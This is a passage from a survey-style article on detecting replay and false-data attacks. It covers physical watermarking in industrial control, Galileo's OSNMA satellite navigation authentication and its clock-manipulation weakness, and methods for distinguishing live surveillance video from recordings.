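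This condition can be hard to meet, as Natanz shows. Stuxnet's looped recording of sensor readings would have failed a watermark test. But the malware sat inside the controller, where it could have read any watermark that the plant's own program generated, so attackers who expected the test could have prepared for it.

Weerakkody and colleagues suggest encrypting the commands, because actuators usually have more computing power than sensors. They also warn that the watermark needs a cryptographically secure random number generator, because with a simple one, an insider who reconstructs enough earlier watermarks may be able to predict all the later ones. Rubio-Hernán and colleagues instead propose switching the watermark among several random distributions, so that the attacker has less time to learn each one. In their simulations, switching every 7 time steps worked better than switching every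 20, but they tested this against the same kind of attacker as before, not one who had adapted to the switching.

Some attacks leave the watermark intact. If somebody warms a temperature sensor by three degrees, its reading still follows the random changes in the heater. Weerakkody and colleagues point out that watermarks don't help against false data injection when the added error is independent of the defender's commands. An attacker who controls some actuators can also design sabotage that leaves the watermark intact and barely shows in the residual.

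### Secrets in the dynamics, the sensor data and the timing

Weerakkody and colleagues propose a moving-target defense for these cases. The defender attaches an extra physical system to the plant, such as a circuit that takes part of the plant's state as its input. The circuit's resistances and capacitances keep changing in a random sequence generated from a secret starting number, or seed. Extra sensors measure the circuit's output, and the defender uses the seed to calculate what that output should be, given the plant's ordinary readings. An attacker who disturbs the plant also disturbs the circuit, but can't calculate which false output to report without the seed.

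They tested this in the simulated four-tank plant against a covert attacker, which ordinary process models and watermarks both fail to detect. The attacker changed the voltage of the pumps. An attacker who knew the circuit's changing behavior stayed hidden even with a change of 5 volts, but a change of 0.2 volts was enough to reveal one who didn't, at a false-alarm rate of one in ten million tests.

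This method depends entirely on keeping the seed secret. The team hadn't built the hardware or tested an attacker who tries to learn the circuit's behavior from its output, although they expected such an attacker to gain little when the behavior changes at every step. In another version, the plant switches among several operating modes. This can help identify which sensors are false, but the unplanned changes probably worsen control, and the analysis assumes the attacker doesn't use the plant's readings or commands.

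Watermarking the sensor data instead of the commands avoids the loss of control performance. Liu and colleagues describe a scheme by Ferrari and Teixeira in which each sensor's output passes through a secret filter before transmission, and the receiver reverses the filter. The filter's settings change from time to time, so the receiver reconstructs an old recording incorrectly. A recording made under the current settings can still pass. The scheme also can't detect a false signal that enters at the sensor, because the filter comes after it.

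*Scanning the Cycle* (Ahmed, Ochoa and colleagues, 2021) describes a test signal hidden in the timing of an industrial controller, which repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. The controller adds secret random delays to this cycle, and a monitor checks whether the timing of its messages reflects them. Replayed messages would show the wrong delays. But the check would not catch a false reading from a gauge, because the controller would pass it on with the right timing.

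### Silencing an active sensor

Radar, ultrasonic distance sensors and some magnetic wheel-speed sensors already send out a signal and measure what comes back. *PyCRA* (Shoukry et al., 2015) proposed switching off the outgoing signal for brief, random moments. The sensor should then receive only background noise, so any signal that still arrives must come from somebody else.

An attacker can't predict the silences but may notice them and stop transmitting. PyCRA relies on the attacker's equipment needing some time to react, during which the false signal continues. Shin and colleagues (2016) replied in *Sampling Race* that the detector's speed is also limited, because it measures the signal only at separate moments. If the detector measures every ten microseconds and the attacker can react in two, the false signal may stop before the next measurement.

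The defender can sample faster, but the attacker can also buy faster equipment. PyCRA's security therefore depends on whether the defender's hardware can sample faster than the attacker's can react, rather than on a secret, as a watermark's does. PyCRA may still be useful if the defender can firmly establish how quickly the attacker could react. It can't help with passive sensors such as thermometers, which send out no signal for the defender to switch off.

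### Recent work on when and how to probe

Two papers from 2026 apply active detection to systems that combine several sensors. The first, Tian, Li and Zhong's *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (September 2026), looks for attacks that stay below the alarm threshold. It assumes that some sensors are secure and others are suspect. The method uses data from the secure sensors to calculate the range of readings a suspect sensor could produce if no one had tampered with it. It also calculates the range an attacker would be likely to report. It then makes small changes to the commands, chosen to push the two ranges apart until a false reading falls outside the first range.

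In their simulation, an attacker falsified a drone's satellite navigation and LiDAR readings, while its inertial sensors and barometer were secure. The weaker of two attacks became visible after 1.7 seconds in the satellite readings and 4.6 seconds in the LiDAR readings. The stronger attack became visible after 0.7 and 1.4 seconds, respectively. The added test commands could change the drone's acceleration by up to 2 metres per second squared along each axis, about a fifth of gravity, which is a noticeable disturbance.

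The attacker in this study knows the drone's dynamics, its controller and the alarm threshold. The study doesn't list the added commands among the things the attacker knows, and an attacker who could read them could calculate the right response. In the simulation, the defender starts probing when the attack begins, although the attack never triggers an alarm. A real defender would need another reason to suspect an attack, or would have to probe regularly.

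The other paper, *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, April 2026), considers when a probe is worthwhile. Its system keeps a running estimate of the probability that each sensor is false. It probes a sensor when this probability is in a middle range and stops using sensors that it judges to be false. Suppose a probe gives the right answer 90% of the time. If a sensor is as likely to be false as genuine, the probe reduces the chance of misjudging it from 50% to 10%. If the probability that the sensor is false is only 5%, the probe doesn't reduce the chance of error, because the sensor would still be more likely genuine than false even if the probe indicated that it was false.

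Andersson and Dán assume that an attacker may falsify any sensor but can't change the commands or the software. They tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole using a wheel sensor, a camera and an inertial sensor. Over 50 runs of each attack, the pole fell less often with the probing version than with a passive version, especially when several sensors were attacked. In one test, the wheel sensor's readings became genuine again while the inertial sensor's were still false. The probing version stopped treating the wheel sensor as suspect sooner than the passive version did.

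The attacks added fixed errors and didn't respond to the probes, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method works against adaptive attackers. The results also depended on the method's settings. When the researchers tuned the method on data without attacks, the best setting was never to probe, because probing has a downside and there were no attacks to detect.

Most watermark theory applies to linear systems, in which doubling a command doubles its effect. For these systems, engineers can calculate exactly how much a watermark worsens control performance and how much it changes the residual. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) explains that these calculations don't carry over easily to nonlinear systems, and proposes a way to design watermarks for them.

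Watermarking is harder still for a robot that relies on a camera, because nobody can write down a simple equation for how each pixel will change. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to make the prediction instead, using a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target without hitting a person's moving arm. The network reduces each image to a short list of numbers and predicts how they should change in response to the robot's commands, including the watermark. A form of CUSUM adds up the differences between the predicted and received images. The system also adjusts the size of the watermark as the evidence of an attack changes, and training penalizes it for bringing the robot too close to the person.

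If the evidence of a replay persists, the robot ignores the camera and relies on its motion sensors while it slows to a stop. The design assumes that the attacker can replace the images but can't observe the watermark or falsify the motion sensor readings. If those readings were false too, the robot would have no reliable measurements to guide its emergency stop.

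## Signing satellite navigation data at the source

A satellite navigation receiver only receives signals, so it can't send the satellites a secret test signal and check the response. But the satellites' operator can add a code to the broadcast that nobody can produce without the key. Supporters of this approach argue that a receiver then no longer has to judge a signal by its power, shape or direction. Better equipment can help an attacker imitate those features more closely, but it doesn't help them produce a valid code.

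The result is also easier to interpret, because a cryptographic code is either correct or incorrect, whereas a power or distortion check compares a noisy measurement with a chosen threshold. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, sets a minimum code length of 40 bits, which gives an attacker about a one in 1.1 trillion chance of guessing a code correctly.

Psiaki and Humphreys consider shared-key encryption the strongest form of cryptographic protection. The satellite and the receiver use the same secret key to generate the ranging code, the pattern whose arrival time the receiver measures. Military GPS signals work this way. The method doesn't suit public signals, because the operator would have to deliver secret keys to billions of devices, and anyone who extracted a key from one of them could imitate the satellites.

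Digital signatures avoid this problem. The operator signs with a private key, and receivers check the signature with a public key that can't create new ones. But satellites send data very slowly. Galileo reserves 40 bits every two seconds for authentication, so a common type of 512-bit signature would take about 26 seconds to send. Galileo's designers therefore used one signature to support a long series of much shorter codes.

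### How OSNMA authenticates a message

The resulting service is Open Service Navigation Message Authentication, or OSNMA. It authenticates the navigation message, in which each satellite describes its orbit and clock. Galileo divides the message into blocks of 30 seconds, and the usual check takes three of them:

1. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data, and the receiver stores them.
2. In the next block, the receiver gets a short code called a tag. The operator calculated the tag from the data, the satellite's identity, the time and a key that is still secret.
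3. In the third block, the satellites broadcast the key. The receiver checks that the key is genuine, uses it to calculate the tag for the stored data, and compares the result with the tag it received earlier. If they match, the data came from Galileo and nobody has altered them.

An attacker who wants to forge the data has to supply the tag in step 2, before the key is public, so they can't use the published key to make the tag.

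The receiver also has to know that the key itself is genuine. The operator creates the keys in advance, starting with a random secret key and applying a one-way function, called a hash, again and again:

*K*ᵢ = Hash(*K*ᵢ₊₁)

A hash is easy to calculate, but there is no practical way to reverse it. The satellites disclose the keys in the opposite order from the one in which the operator made them. A receiver that has key 100 can't calculate key 101, but when key 101 arrives, it can check that hashing it once gives key 100. The receiver can still check a new key after missing a few. If it loses the signal in a tunnel and the next key it gets is 111, it hashes that key eleven times to get key 100.

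The last key the operator calculates, *K*₀, is called the root key. It carries the digital signature, which the receiver checks with Galileo's public key. The receiver may get the public key over the air too, so it checks that key against a stored number that summarizes all the public keys the operator has approved. According to the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025), receivers can get this number only from the service's website, where certificates authenticate it. The operator expects to replace the number less than once a decade.

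All trust in the satellites' messages therefore depends on material the receiver has downloaded. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* explains that this stored material doesn't have to be secret, but the receiver must protect it from alteration. Anyone who could replace it could make the receiver trust a different set of keys.

Only some Galileo satellites transmit OSNMA data at any given time, and the selection changes. Those satellites also send tags for the other satellites' data, which the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) call cross-authentication. This saves space and lets the receiver authenticate a satellite that isn't sending tags.

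These checks delay a receiver's first authenticated position. If the receiver already holds the public key and a verified root key, it gets that position within 130 seconds of being switched on in 95% of cases. Without the root key, it takes up to 300 seconds in the same share of cases. A receiver that also lacks the public key may need up to six hours, because the satellites broadcast that key only every six hours. Once a receiver is running, the operator aims to supply new tags for at least four satellites every 30 seconds, at least 95% of the time.

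### Why the receiver needs a clock it can trust

Once a key is disclosed, anyone can use it to create valid tags for the period it covered. A correct tag is therefore evidence of origin only if the receiver got it before the key became public, and the receiver needs to know the time to confirm that. It can't take the time from the satellite signals, because those are the signals it is trying to check.

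EUSPA, the EU agency that operates Galileo's services, requires the receiver's clock to be within 30 seconds of Galileo's. For receivers with less accurate clocks, the satellites also send tags whose keys stay secret for another five minutes, which relaxes the limit to five minutes. The receiver must get its time from a secure source, such as an independent clock or a secure network connection. A receiver that can't meet the requirement must not use OSNMA.

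Thirty seconds is a generous limit for an electronic clock, so drift is less of a danger than someone setting the clock wrong. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) estimates how long a clock can run without correction by dividing the permitted error by the daily error. By this method, a clock that gains a second a day could run for about a month.

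The same study found a weakness in how receivers apply the requirement. A receiver can't observe the true time, so it checks whether its own clock agrees with the time in the broadcast. If it sets that clock from a source that others can tamper with, both times can be wrong and still agree. The receiver will then accept tags made with keys that have long been public. Wang and colleagues confirmed this on two commercial and two software receivers, without breaking OSNMA's cryptography.

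They recommend that receivers use a trusted time source, reject implausible backward jumps in time, and turn off OSNMA authentication when they can't trust the time source. For receivers that get the time over the internet, they recommend a protocol that authenticates the time server. They reported the problem to Galileo's help desk and to the receiver makers Septentrio and u-blox, but their paper doesn't mention a reply.

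The operator's instructions already required a secure time source, so the finding concerns receivers that don't have one. Buyers may find it hard to identify these receivers because, according to the European Union's service definition, implementation is left to manufacturers and there are no current plans to certify receivers. A product can therefore support OSNMA without the secure time source that OSNMA's security depends on.

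### Genuine data that arrives late

Even with a perfect clock, OSNMA establishes the origin of the data more firmly than their freshness. The 30-second limit rules out a week-old recording but not a much shorter delay. A delay of one millisecond adds 300 kilometres to a pseudorange but leaves the message unchanged, so every tag remains valid. Signed video has a similar limitation, because its signature stays valid when somebody replays it.

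In its comparison of Galileo's services, the service definition likewise lists OSNMA as authenticating data but not ranging, which is the measurement of distance from signal arrival times.

Psiaki and Humphreys rate defenses against 13 attacks, seven of which copy a genuine signal in some way. Three of those seven are forms of meaconing. In the other four, which can be called estimate-and-replay attacks, the attacker works out each unpredictable bit as it arrives and puts it into a false signal. The remaining six attacks don't copy unpredictable bits.

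| Defense | Six attacks that don't copy unpredictable bits | Four estimate-and-replay attacks | Three forms of meaconing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed messages | High | Low | Low |
| Signed messages and a check of bit timing | High | Intermediate | Low |
| Fully encrypted ranging codes | High | Intermediate | Low |
| Signed messages with bit-timing, power and drift checks | High | High | Intermediate |

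Signed messages alone rate high against every attack that has to invent the bits and low against every attack that copies them. The ratings date from 2016, before Galileo settled on its final design, and were given to a system that signs the data directly. They should still apply to OSNMA, because a valid tag is no better than a signature at confirming a signal's exact arrival time.

Encrypted ranging codes protect the part of the signal that the receiver uses for timing. They make estimate-and-replay attacks harder because each element of the code is far shorter than a data bit, so the attacker has much less signal from which to estimate it. But they don't stop meaconing, because the attacker rebroadcasts a delayed copy of the correct code.

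Civil receivers can also use encrypted signals without the key. Psiaki and Humphreys describe a method in which a receiver records the military GPS signal, which looks like noise to it, and compares the recording with one from a secure site. If both contain the same hidden code, the signal is genuine. The method needs no change to the satellites, but it needs a network of secure receivers and a communications link. It has the same ratings as full encryption, including the low rating against meaconing.

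The combination in the last row of the table works better because each check blocks a way around another. To copy an unpredictable bit without delay, the attacker has to start transmitting before knowing its value, and will often guess wrong at first. The bit-timing check looks for these early errors. The attacker can avoid them by waiting, but the drift check can then detect the sudden delay. If the attacker increases the delay gradually, the bit-timing check has more time to find the errors. The power check makes it harder to overpower the real signal.

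Drift checks also make the delay in authentication less of a problem. If a false position can move only slowly without raising an alarm, it can't go far in the minute or so before the receiver verifies the message.

The combination rates only intermediate against meaconing. A meaconer's signal contains no wrong guesses, so the receiver can detect it only by its delay and added power. A short delay may be hard to distinguish from ordinary clock error.

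### Can unpredictable bits reveal a replay?

Psiaki and Humphreys thought that signed messages with a careful bit-timing check could protect the timing measurements about as well as encrypted codes, but other specialists doubted it. In *Detection of Replay Attacks to GNSS based on Partial Correlations*, Seco-Granados, Gómez-Casco and colleagues (2020) tested the idea in simulations based on Galileo's signal.

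Galileo sends its message as symbols that last four milliseconds each. The team's detector measures how well the incoming signal matches the expected one at the start and at the end of each unpredictable symbol. With a genuine signal, the two values are the same apart from noise. A spoofer who copies without delay makes errors at the start but has usually worked out the symbol by the end. The most successful of the five detectors they tried averages the difference over *N* symbols:

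*R* = | (1/*N*) Σ (*B*start − *B*end) |

Here *B* is the strength of the match. Suppose the real signal contributes 1 at both ends of the symbol, and an equally strong false signal contributes 0.6 at the start and 1 at the end. The totals are 1.6 and 2 if the signals reinforce each other, and 0.4 and 0 if they cancel, so the difference is 0.4 either way. A detector based on the ratio of the two values did much worse, because the ratio could be above or below one depending on how the signals combined.

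The detector needs many symbols to average out the noise. To detect 90% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 2%, it needed about 110 symbols when the spoofer and the receiver got the real signal equally well, and about 380 when the spoofer's reception was roughly three times stronger. The message design the team assumed provides at least 80 unpredictable symbols every 15 seconds. The receiver could detect the attack almost certainly within 15 seconds in the easiest of four cases, and within 60 seconds in the hardest. Those cases don't include the spoofer with the strongest reception, for which collecting the 380 symbols would take about 71 seconds.

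To hide the errors, the spoofer must read the symbols reliably before sending them. This means lagging behind the real signal by 26 microseconds with very good reception, or by 271 microseconds with weaker reception and a stricter accuracy requirement. A sudden lag of that size would stand out against the receiver's clock. An ordinary crystal clock is uncertain by about 0.1 microseconds per second, so the spoofer would have to build up the lag over 260 seconds in the first case and 2,710 seconds in the second. The receiver therefore has more than four minutes to finish a test that takes about one minute.

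A better clock increases this advantage. Seco-Granados and colleagues estimate that a crystal kept at a constant temperature in a small oven is about a thousand times more stable, which would extend the 260 seconds to roughly three days.

These figures apply only if the receiver is already tracking the real signals when the attack begins and also checks for jamming and for jumps in time. After several minutes without the real signals, an ordinary clock is too uncertain to reveal the lag. The study doesn't cover a receiver that starts up during an attack.

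The false-alarm rate is high for continuous use. A test that runs once a minute with a 2% error rate would produce about 29 false alarms a day for each satellite. Seco-Granados and colleagues suggest using other indicators to filter these out, and they list lowering the rate as future work. They tested the detector on one satellite at a time, though, and a spoofer would have to evade it on several at once to control the position the receiver computes.

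The results also depend on how much of each symbol the detector examines. In one simulated case, the detector needed 210 symbols when it examined 0.125 milliseconds at each end of a symbol, and 670 when it examined 0.25 milliseconds. At the assumed rate, 670 symbols take about two minutes, which is still less than 260 seconds but leaves a much smaller margin than 210 symbols would.

An adaptive attacker could do better by learning which parts of which symbols the receiver compares. The team therefore suggests that the receiver choose them at random, but left a full analysis for later. They also used a message layout from before the service began, so the exact times may differ today. Their simulations show that this kind of replay detection is feasible, but don't measure how well any commercial receiver performs.

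### When authentication fails without an attack

Receivers can also fail to authenticate genuine signals. *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026), from RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for more resilient navigation, reports on measurements that Finnish researchers made in eastern Estonia during real jamming, with no spoofing signals present. Their receiver never lost the satellites completely, but it failed to authenticate some of them, and authentication was available less of the time.

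One wrong bit makes a tag useless, so interference that only slightly degrades an ordinary position can stop authentication. Manufacturers have to decide what a receiver should do when a check fails. If it treats every failure as spoofing, it will raise false alarms wherever there is jamming. If it switches to unauthenticated data without warning, users lose the protection where interference is common.

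### The service in 2026

OSNMA began public testing in November 2021 and entered service on 24 July 2025. The European Union's service definition allows its use only for purposes that don't affect the safety of human life, and doesn't guarantee that a position calculated with OSNMA is authentic. In *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA*, the European GNSS Service Centre (2026) acknowledges that the service "does not prevent spoofing" or protect against jamming. OSNMA helps systems identify navigation data that they can't authenticate.

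The first application designed to use OSNMA was the smart tachograph, which records when and where trucks and buses travel. Since December 2025, the EU has required all newly registered trucks and buses to have one that supports OSNMA. Authorities use tachographs to enforce limits on driving time, so a driver who breaks the limits has a reason to help falsify the record. OSNMA makes navigation data harder to forge, but a tachograph still needs other protection against replayed signals and physical tampering. An EU-supported project combined OSNMA with further anti-spoofing techniques for tachographs.

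The European Space Agency (ESA) has field-tested OSNMA at Jammertest in Norway. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that receivers distinguished Galileo's messages from maliciously modified ones. It gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and altering messages is the kind of attack that OSNMA is best suited to catch. Since the service began, ESA has also used a worldwide network of stations to verify the authentication of every Galileo satellite's broadcasts.

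Galileo's next step is to protect the ranging signal with its planned Signal Authentication Service, which will use encrypted ranging codes alongside OSNMA. On 16 September 2026, five satellites transmitted the new signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands calculated their positions from it. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) describes the test, which took place partly at that year's Jammertest. EUSPA's *Galileo achieves first-ever civil authenticated GNSS position using Signal Authentication Service (SAS)* (2026) calls the result the first civil position authenticated through both navigation data and ranging.

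Validation and accreditation of the new service are due in 2027. ESA expects it to help receivers reject a wide range of spoofing attacks when they use it with OSNMA. If Psiaki and Humphreys' ratings are right, encrypted codes will do little against meaconing, so receivers will still need to check power, drift and direction. According to the service definition, the new service also cannot authenticate in real time.

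GPS has no comparable service for civil users. Wang and colleagues describe OSNMA as the only navigation message authentication operating on any satellite navigation system. Psiaki and Humphreys explained in 2016 that the older civil GPS signal doesn't have enough spare bits for signatures, so the United States would have to add them to a newer signal, which would require money and political agreement. Galileo may provide some of this protection first. EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* says that future versions will carry information for authenticating the navigation data on the older GPS signal. The timing of the GPS signals would remain unauthenticated.

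## Surveillance cameras: telling live video from a recording

Unlike Galileo's navigation messages, the video from many surveillance cameras carries no proof of who produced it. Secure versions of the usual video protocols exist, but Sophos reported in 2019 that researchers at the security company Forescout rarely saw them in use. An attacker who gets between an unprotected camera and the guard's screen can replace the live video with an old recording, and the guard has only the picture to judge by.

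### One alleged crime and several demonstrations

A lottery fraud in Iowa is the real case closest to the film plot, although nobody alleged a replay. Eddie Tipton worked in information security for the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran the Hot Lotto game. On 20 November 2010 he entered the room with the computers that picked the winning numbers. Prosecutors said that one of the room's cameras recorded only one second per minute that day, according to Iowa State University's *Hot Lotto scandal prompts security changes*. The evidence that Tipton had changed the camera's settings was indirect. IBTimes UK quotes a filing in which prosecutors said that four of the five people who controlled the settings would deny changing them, and that Tipton was the fifth.

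No court ruling settled the point. In 2015 a jury convicted Tipton of tampering with a lottery computer, not with the camera. The Iowa Court of Appeals' *State of Iowa vs. Eddie Tipton* (2016) upheld that conviction on circumstantial evidence, and its summary of the evidence leaves out the camera setting. The state's Supreme Court then threw out the conviction because prosecutors had brought the charge too late (Laird, 2017, *Supreme Court’s lottery ruling a lesson for Iowa law enforcement*). Six days later Tipton pleaded guilty to a different charge and told the judge that he had written code into the lottery software that let him predict winning numbers. His account, as reported in CBS News' *Mastermind Of Lottery Fraud Admits He Rigged Jackpots*, doesn't mention a camera. A colleague had identified him from ordinary convenience store footage of the ticket purchase.

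Missing footage is also easier to detect than a replay. Counting frames would reveal a camera that records only one second in sixty, but it would not reveal a replay, because a replay delivers every frame on schedule.

The known replays of camera footage come from researchers. At the Black Hat security conference in 2013, Craig Heffner froze the picture on an administrator's screen. In *Exploiting Network Surveillance Cameras Like a Hollywood Hacker* (2014), Heffner lists flaws in cameras from six manufacturers and says their users included banks and prisons. In 2015, Eric Van Albert and Zach Banks replaced a live feed with a loop between the camera and the screen (*Heists go Hollywood with DefCon hacks*, 2015). Sandia National Laboratories, an American research center, set out to reproduce their demonstration to study defenses. In 2019, Forescout's team made a video recorder on a test network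 show old footage as live.

*SurFi* (Lakshmanan, Bang and colleagues, 2019) cited two attacks when describing the threat, the demonstrations of 2013 and 2015. They show that replay is feasible, but not how often criminals use it.

### Searching for repeated frames

Forensic investigators search video for repetition, and a similar search could have exposed Stuxnet's 21-second loop. Nagothu, Schwell and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Study on Smart Online Frame Forging Attacks against Video Surveillance System* that most methods extract features from short stretches of footage and look for similar stretches in the stored recordings. The search takes so much computing time that investigators usually run it after the intruder has left.

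A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces about 2.6 million frames a day. Comparing each new frame with the previous day's footage would take about 78 million comparisons a second. If two genuine frames had a one-in-a-billion chance of looking like copies, the search would raise a false alarm about every 13 seconds. Practical methods make far fewer comparisons, but they still have to deal with scenes that barely change. Lakshmanan and colleagues point out that genuine footage of an empty corridor or a closed jewelry shop is nearly identical from one moment to the next. A stricter definition of a copy would reduce the false alarms, but then slightly altering a recording would be enough to hide it.

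Nagothu and colleagues demonstrated a replay attack that adapted to changes in the scene. Their software, running on a small computer that stood in for a compromised camera, kept a recent recording of the empty room and replaced it with a new one when the light changed or somebody moved an object. The guard would no longer see daylight at night, and anyone searching stored footage for the source of the replay would have to keep up as that source changed.

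Investigators can often identify a camera from the noise its sensor leaves in each frame, but this check doesn't expose the replay, because the same camera made the recording. A watermark that the server adds to incoming video doesn't help either, because the server would add it to the false footage too. However, the replay needed a still scene, and Nagothu and colleagues expected it to work less well on a busy street. *Detection of Dynamic Frame Alteration in IoT Video Streams* describes dynamic frame alteration as subtler than a simple replay, and finds that earlier methods for spotting unusual video are often inadequate against it.

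### Comparing the video with Wi-Fi signals

If the picture alone can't show whether video is live or recorded, a second sensor in the same room might. People moving around a room change how Wi-Fi signals travel through it, and a receiver can measure those changes. SurFi, a system built by Lakshmanan and colleagues, checks whether the changes match the movements in the video.

When the Wi-Fi signal shows that somebody has started to move, the software follows 25 points on the person's body in the video and selects the one that moves most. It then compares the video with the Wi-Fi signal and gives one point for each of these matches:

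1. The movement starts at the same time in both, to within 2.5 seconds.
2. It ends at the same time, to within 2 seconds.
3. It repeats at the same rate, to within 0.25 cycles per second.

The software averages the score over several movements, and a low average indicates a replay.

The team tested SurFi in one office, 4.9 by 2.6 metres, with two laptops 1.6 metres apart on a table. Four people each performed three movements 21 times: raising and lowering an arm, thumping the table, and clapping. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, SurFi detected 36% of replays when it analysed a single movement and 98.8% when it analysed five. Each movement lasted 10 to 30 seconds, so reaching 98.8% takes between 50 seconds and two and a half minutes of movement.

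The test made detection easier than it might be in practice. The false video always showed a different movement from the one in the room, and the three movements had rates of 0.6, 1 and 1.6 cycles per second. SurFi tolerates a difference of only 0.25, so comparing the rates should almost always have exposed the replay. The scores fit this explanation. Genuine video averaged between 2.5 and 2.8 points, and false video about 0.8. Start and end times each varied at random over ten seconds, so two unrelated movements would match on the start 44% of the time and on the end 36% of the time. Those matches alone would average 0.8 points, which leaves almost nothing for the rate. If the recording had shown the same kind of movement as the room, false video would probably have averaged about 1.8, much closer to the score for genuine video.

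The 0.1% false-alarm rate is also less certain than it looks. The team made its five-movement sequences by randomly combining the same 252 recorded trials, so the sequences aren't separate observations. The tests didn't include footage of an empty room, which should be easier to catch because the Wi-Fi signal would show movement and the video would show none.

People outside the room can distort SurFi's readings. SurFi detected people walking past when its receiver was 0.9 metres from a corridor, but not when it was 3.6 metres away. Each new room may need its own thresholds.

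Lakshmanan and colleagues assumed that the attacker can't replay the Wi-Fi measurements, because nobody was known to have done it. They also considered an intruder who copies the movements in the recording. They thought this would be hard to keep up over several movements, but left testing it for later work.

### Putting an unpredictable image in front of the camera

A defender can also change the scene and check that the change appears in the video, the same approach as physical watermarking in a plant. *Using Visual Challenges to Verify the Integrity of Security Cameras* (Valente and Cárdenas, 2015) proposes placing a display within the camera's view. A separate computer, the verifier, sends the display a new random string every few seconds, as plain text or a QR code. It then reads the string from the incoming video and checks that it matches the one it sent. The shortest strings tested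 had 50 letters and digits, so an old recording has practically no chance of containing the right one.

The camera needs no special features for the test, so the method works with old equipment. It can also expose problems that a signature can't, such as when someone has turned the camera or stolen its secret keys. If the verifier keeps a secure log of the strings, investigators can check stored footage later.

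The strings were harder to read from real video than from a clean image. The software made several black-and-white versions of each frame and accepted a QR code if it could read the code in any version. This raised the share of readable codes from 70–99%, depending on their length, to 90–100%. With plain text, the software read about 89–93% of the characters correctly.

For QR codes, the verifier raises an alarm if it reads a wrong string or fails to read four codes in a row. Valente and Cárdenas never saw more than two failures in a row without an attack, so they had no false alarms. But they tested only 600 codes, 100 at each of six lengths, which would take half an hour at one code every three seconds. If failures are independent, four in a row would occur about three times a day when 10% of codes are unreadable, and about once every ten years when 1% are. Glare or a person standing in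 front of the display would block several codes in a row, so a camera in regular use would have more false alarms than this calculation suggests.

Valente and Cárdenas tested three kinds of attacker. The first didn't know about the display and replayed old footage, which the verifier detected immediately with either type of string.

The second attacker knew the alarm rule and tried not to trigger it. The verifier tolerates a few unreadable QR codes, so this attacker could hide the scene for about nine seconds at a time. Valente and Cárdenas calculate that a stricter rule and a new code every second would reduce this to about two seconds. Plain text left no such gap. A false or hidden string raised its error rate from about 10% to 85% or more, so a single bad frame set off the alarm. Text was read less accurately than QR codes but was more secure, because the verifier could distinguish a slightly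 misread string from a missing one.

The third attacker copied the current string from the live picture onto old footage, so the verifier would find the right string and accept the video. Valente and Cárdenas suggest looking for signs of editing, and show one forged frame in which a forensic tool made the pasted area stand out. They give no detection rate and had not built an automatic test. They hoped an attacker would have too little time to hide the editing before the next string appeared. That was reasonable in 2015, but software now routinely alters live video, for example to add artificial backgrounds to video calls.

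Physical watermarks have a similar weakness, since they fail if the attacker can read the commands. A compromised camera receives the challenge by filming it, so the defender can't keep the challenge secret from the camera.

### Coded lighting and traces of the power supply

A lamp that flashes in a secret pattern would be simpler than a display, and an earlier recording has only a one-in-a-million chance of matching 20 random flashes. Valente and Cárdenas rejected an on-off light because an attacker who can see its current state can fake the video with two old frames, one with the light on and one with it off. A random string on a display forces the same attacker to edit the picture. Lakshmanan and colleagues object to coded lamps for a different reason: the lamp and the verifier have to share the secret pattern, which gives an attacker something new to steal.

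Ordinary electrical equipment already adds a changing pattern to many recordings. Mains electricity nominally alternates at 60 cycles per second in the United States and 50 in most of Europe and Asia, but the actual frequency varies as supply and demand shift, staying within about 0.02 cycles per second of nominal in the United States. The variation is nearly the same across a power grid at any moment, and it can enter a recording through the hum of appliances or the flicker of lamps.

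Nagothu and colleagues propose extracting this trace from a camera's sound or picture and comparing it with a measurement taken directly from the mains. Live footage should match the fluctuations in the mains at that moment, while a recording carries the fluctuations from when it was made, even if that was only a few minutes ago. The check could therefore catch a recording that somebody has updated to match the current scene.

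The comparison takes time because the fluctuations are small. A basic frequency analysis needs about 100 seconds of signal to separate two frequencies that differ by 0.01 cycles per second, although better methods can work with less. A camera that records no sound may capture no trace of the fluctuations outdoors in daylight. Nagothu and colleagues call a prototype's results encouraging, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates in this study.

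The mains frequency isn't secret, since anyone on the same grid can measure it. Lykourinas and Skodras propose authenticating a camera's feed by hiding the mains signal in it. If a defender's software can insert the signal, its presence alone can't prove that it came from the room. Nagothu and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the check.

### Signed video and trusted hardware

A camera can sign its video much as Galileo's operator signs navigation data. The signature shows where the video came from but not when it was recorded, so the camera also has to sign the time of capture. An old recording inserted on the network would then carry an old time, and changing the time would invalidate the signature. This detects the kind of replay demonstrated by Van Albert and Banks and by Forescout, if the receiver checks the time against a trusted clock. Many older cameras can't sign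 anything, however, and Lakshmanan and colleagues consider them too expensive to replace.

Signing and encryption also fail if the attacker controls the camera's software, because the attacker can replace frames before they are signed or encrypted. In *Towards the Security of Motion Detection-based Video Surveillance on IoT Devices*, Feng, Ye and colleagues built a camera system in 2017 that detects moving objects, then infected it with their own malware. The malware replaced frames that contained movement with earlier ones that didn't, so a passing car never appeared on the monitor.

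Feng and colleagues divide the camera's processor into a secure part and an ordinary part. The secure part contains the motion detector, the memory that holds the video, and a small trusted program. Each read or write request on the chip carries a marker showing which part it came from, and the hardware refuses requests from the ordinary part to alter the video. Malware there can keep running but can't overwrite frames. They report that this barrier slowed the system very little. The barrier protects the video only if the trusted program has no exploitable flaws. In the prototype, a laptop supplied the video instead of a camera, so the experiment didn't test the connection to an image sensor.

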